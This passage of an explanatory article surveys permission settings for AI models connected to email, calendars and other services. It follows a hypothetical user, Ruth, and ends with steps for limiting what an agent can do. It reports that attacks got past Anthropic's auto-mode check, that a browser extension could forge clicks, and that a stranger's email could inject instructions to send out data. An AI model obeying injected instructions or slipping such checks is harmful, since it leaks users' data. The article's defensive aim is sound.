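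An automated check called auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Those included 800 that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that auto mode missed. Using both would therefore have stopped 943 (89.6%), barely more than auto mode alone.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because people let assistants do more work when they don't have to approve each step. The testers also had less to lose than Ruth because they were working in a test environment, and a higher share of people might refuse to send their own mail to a stranger. Still, these differences can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%, at least for plainly dangerous commands.

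Danger is harder to detect automatically when it depends on what the user wants. An automated check may detect a command that erases a disk, but it can't always determine whether Ruth wants the caterer to see her guest list. A determined attacker can also get past it. When the safety organisation Apollo Research wrote attacks to defeat auto mode, the check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

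### Settings in current products

Products have been moving away from asking the user to approve every action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026. Most either asked the user constantly or relied on an automatic reviewer that gave the user little information or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to turn this off.

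ChatGPT now has up to four permission levels for apps, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. It can be set to always ask, to read without asking, to carry out low-risk actions without asking, or to do everything without asking. The last option is available only for some apps and accounts. Anthropic announced on October 22 that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

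| Control | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for each tool | Users choose a level for each app or account; company administrators can switch individual actions on or off | Users and administrators can choose "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" |
| Read-only access | Administrators can limit an app to reading | Users can block the tools that write or delete |
| Acting without asking | "Allow all actions", where available | "Skip all approvals" in the browser extension, formerly "Act without asking" |
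| Administrators' lists | Approved domains, and approved recipients for email or shared files | Approved and blocked websites for the browser extension |
| Records | Requests to apps and their responses, which OpenAI keeps for 30 days for business customers to download | A history of permissions in the browser extension |
| Disconnecting | In settings, for each account | In settings, for each connector |

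Some of these labels are easy to misread. ChatGPT's "Allow read actions" doesn't make an app read-only, because ChatGPT can still ask to make changes and Ruth can still click "Allow" without looking. Claude's "Blocked" setting doesn't depend on her attention. "Needs approval" may be weaker than it sounds, because Hartherz's *Claude*, a setup note for web developers, says that auto mode treats a tool with that setting as allowed. Anthropic offers a separate setting that makes Claude always ask before using a particular tool.

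Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists actions that Claude may not take in any mode, including making purchases, permanently deleting email and following instructions from emails or web pages. The guide also warns that nothing automatically checks Claude's actions when the user skips approvals. In that mode, the ban on following instructions from emails or web pages seems to depend largely on the model recognising them. Constantin reported in July that the Claude extension also did not check whether a click was real, so another browser extension could forge one and start a task.

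The strongest controls are mostly for companies. OpenAI lets administrators restrict a tool's inputs so that, for example, ChatGPT can email only company addresses and search only messages from approved senders. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they hold whatever the model has read. Administrators can also keep new actions switched off until someone reviews them, which would have initially blocked Dropbox's new deletion tools. Ruth has a personal account, so she can't use either control.

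Microsoft Copilot administrators can turn each connected source on or off and introduce it to selected users first, according to PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications*. Notion's limits on its agents' web access and Gemini's switch for phone notifications also control which sources an assistant can reach. These settings are less precise than Claude's, which apply to each tool, but they work even if the user never reads a prompt.

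### Who is responsible?

Vendors take responsibility for some protections but leave the choice of connectors to the customer. Anthropic tells users to connect only services they trust and need. It says that it has not verified the custom connectors users add themselves, and that connected services handle data under their own terms. OpenAI screens custom MCP apps for some known dangers but does not vet or certify them, and it holds customers responsible for checking that a connected service meets their legal requirements.

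In *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP*, the campaign group Privacy International argues that AI companies are shifting the burden of monitoring assistants to people who bought them to save effort. It quotes Anthropic's advice to monitor Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly, and OpenAI's warning that it remained important to monitor ChatGPT's agent. Privacy International wants the industry to settle who bears the risk before it promotes assistants for their ability to change things in other services.

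The vendors have a point about choice, because only Ruth knows whether she trusts the company behind her notes app and whether she still needs the connection. But even with a warning, she can't see how that company stores her token or what its tool descriptions contain, and she can't make the model more resistant to the caterer's email.

Anthropic's own experiment also supports the objection. In it, 86% of paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so a vendor can't reasonably count on users to catch a subtle one. Auto mode does some of the checking for users, but Anthropic still tells them to stay close and review what Claude does when it involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

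A fairer division of responsibility would follow what each party can control. The assistant's vendor can make prompts accurate and restrict where data goes. The company that runs an MCP server can check tokens and keep customers' data separate, and the service behind it can offer narrower scopes. Ruth can decide what to connect and which tools to leave on. These decisions protect her more reliably than answering prompts because she makes them once and the software enforces them.

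### What Ruth can do

Strangers' text could come from any of four sources and reach any of three exits from Ruth's accounts, which makes 12 paths. She can close most of them in four steps.

1. *Disconnect what she doesn't use.* Suppose she no longer needs the assistant in her notes app, or the routine that posts completed tasks to the team chat. Disconnecting the notes app removes one source of strangers' text and puts her notes out of the assistant's reach. Turning off the routine removes an exit. That leaves three sources and two exits, or six paths. She has to turn off the routine in the automation service itself, because disconnecting the service from the assistant would leave the routine running.

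2. *Make access read-only where she can.* If she blocks every email tool that writes, sends or deletes, an injected instruction can't email her data to a stranger or delete her messages. Three paths remain, all ending in the calendar. The count leaves out web links and searches, which can still carry data out. If she uses ChatGPT, Lockdown Mode would limit those routes.

3. *Keep strangers' text away from tools that send.* Claude lets users choose which connectors to switch on in each conversation. Ruth can read her mail in one conversation with the calendar off, then start another to move a meeting and describe the change in her own words. She should turn memory off as well, so that nothing from the email carries over. A stranger's email then can't make the assistant copy her mail into a shared event. Two paths remain, from the calendar and the task list to the calendar. For those she can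 have the assistant ask before each change, and she is more likely to read a prompt that she sees only a few times a week.

4. *Revoke old access at the service itself.* Changing a permission in ChatGPT does not cancel the access that a provider has already granted, and a company that runs an MCP server may keep its own token after Ruth removes the connector. She should therefore open the list of connected apps in her email, calendar, notes and task accounts and remove any she no longer uses. A thief who later breaks into one of those companies, as happened at Drift, would find only tokens that no longer work.
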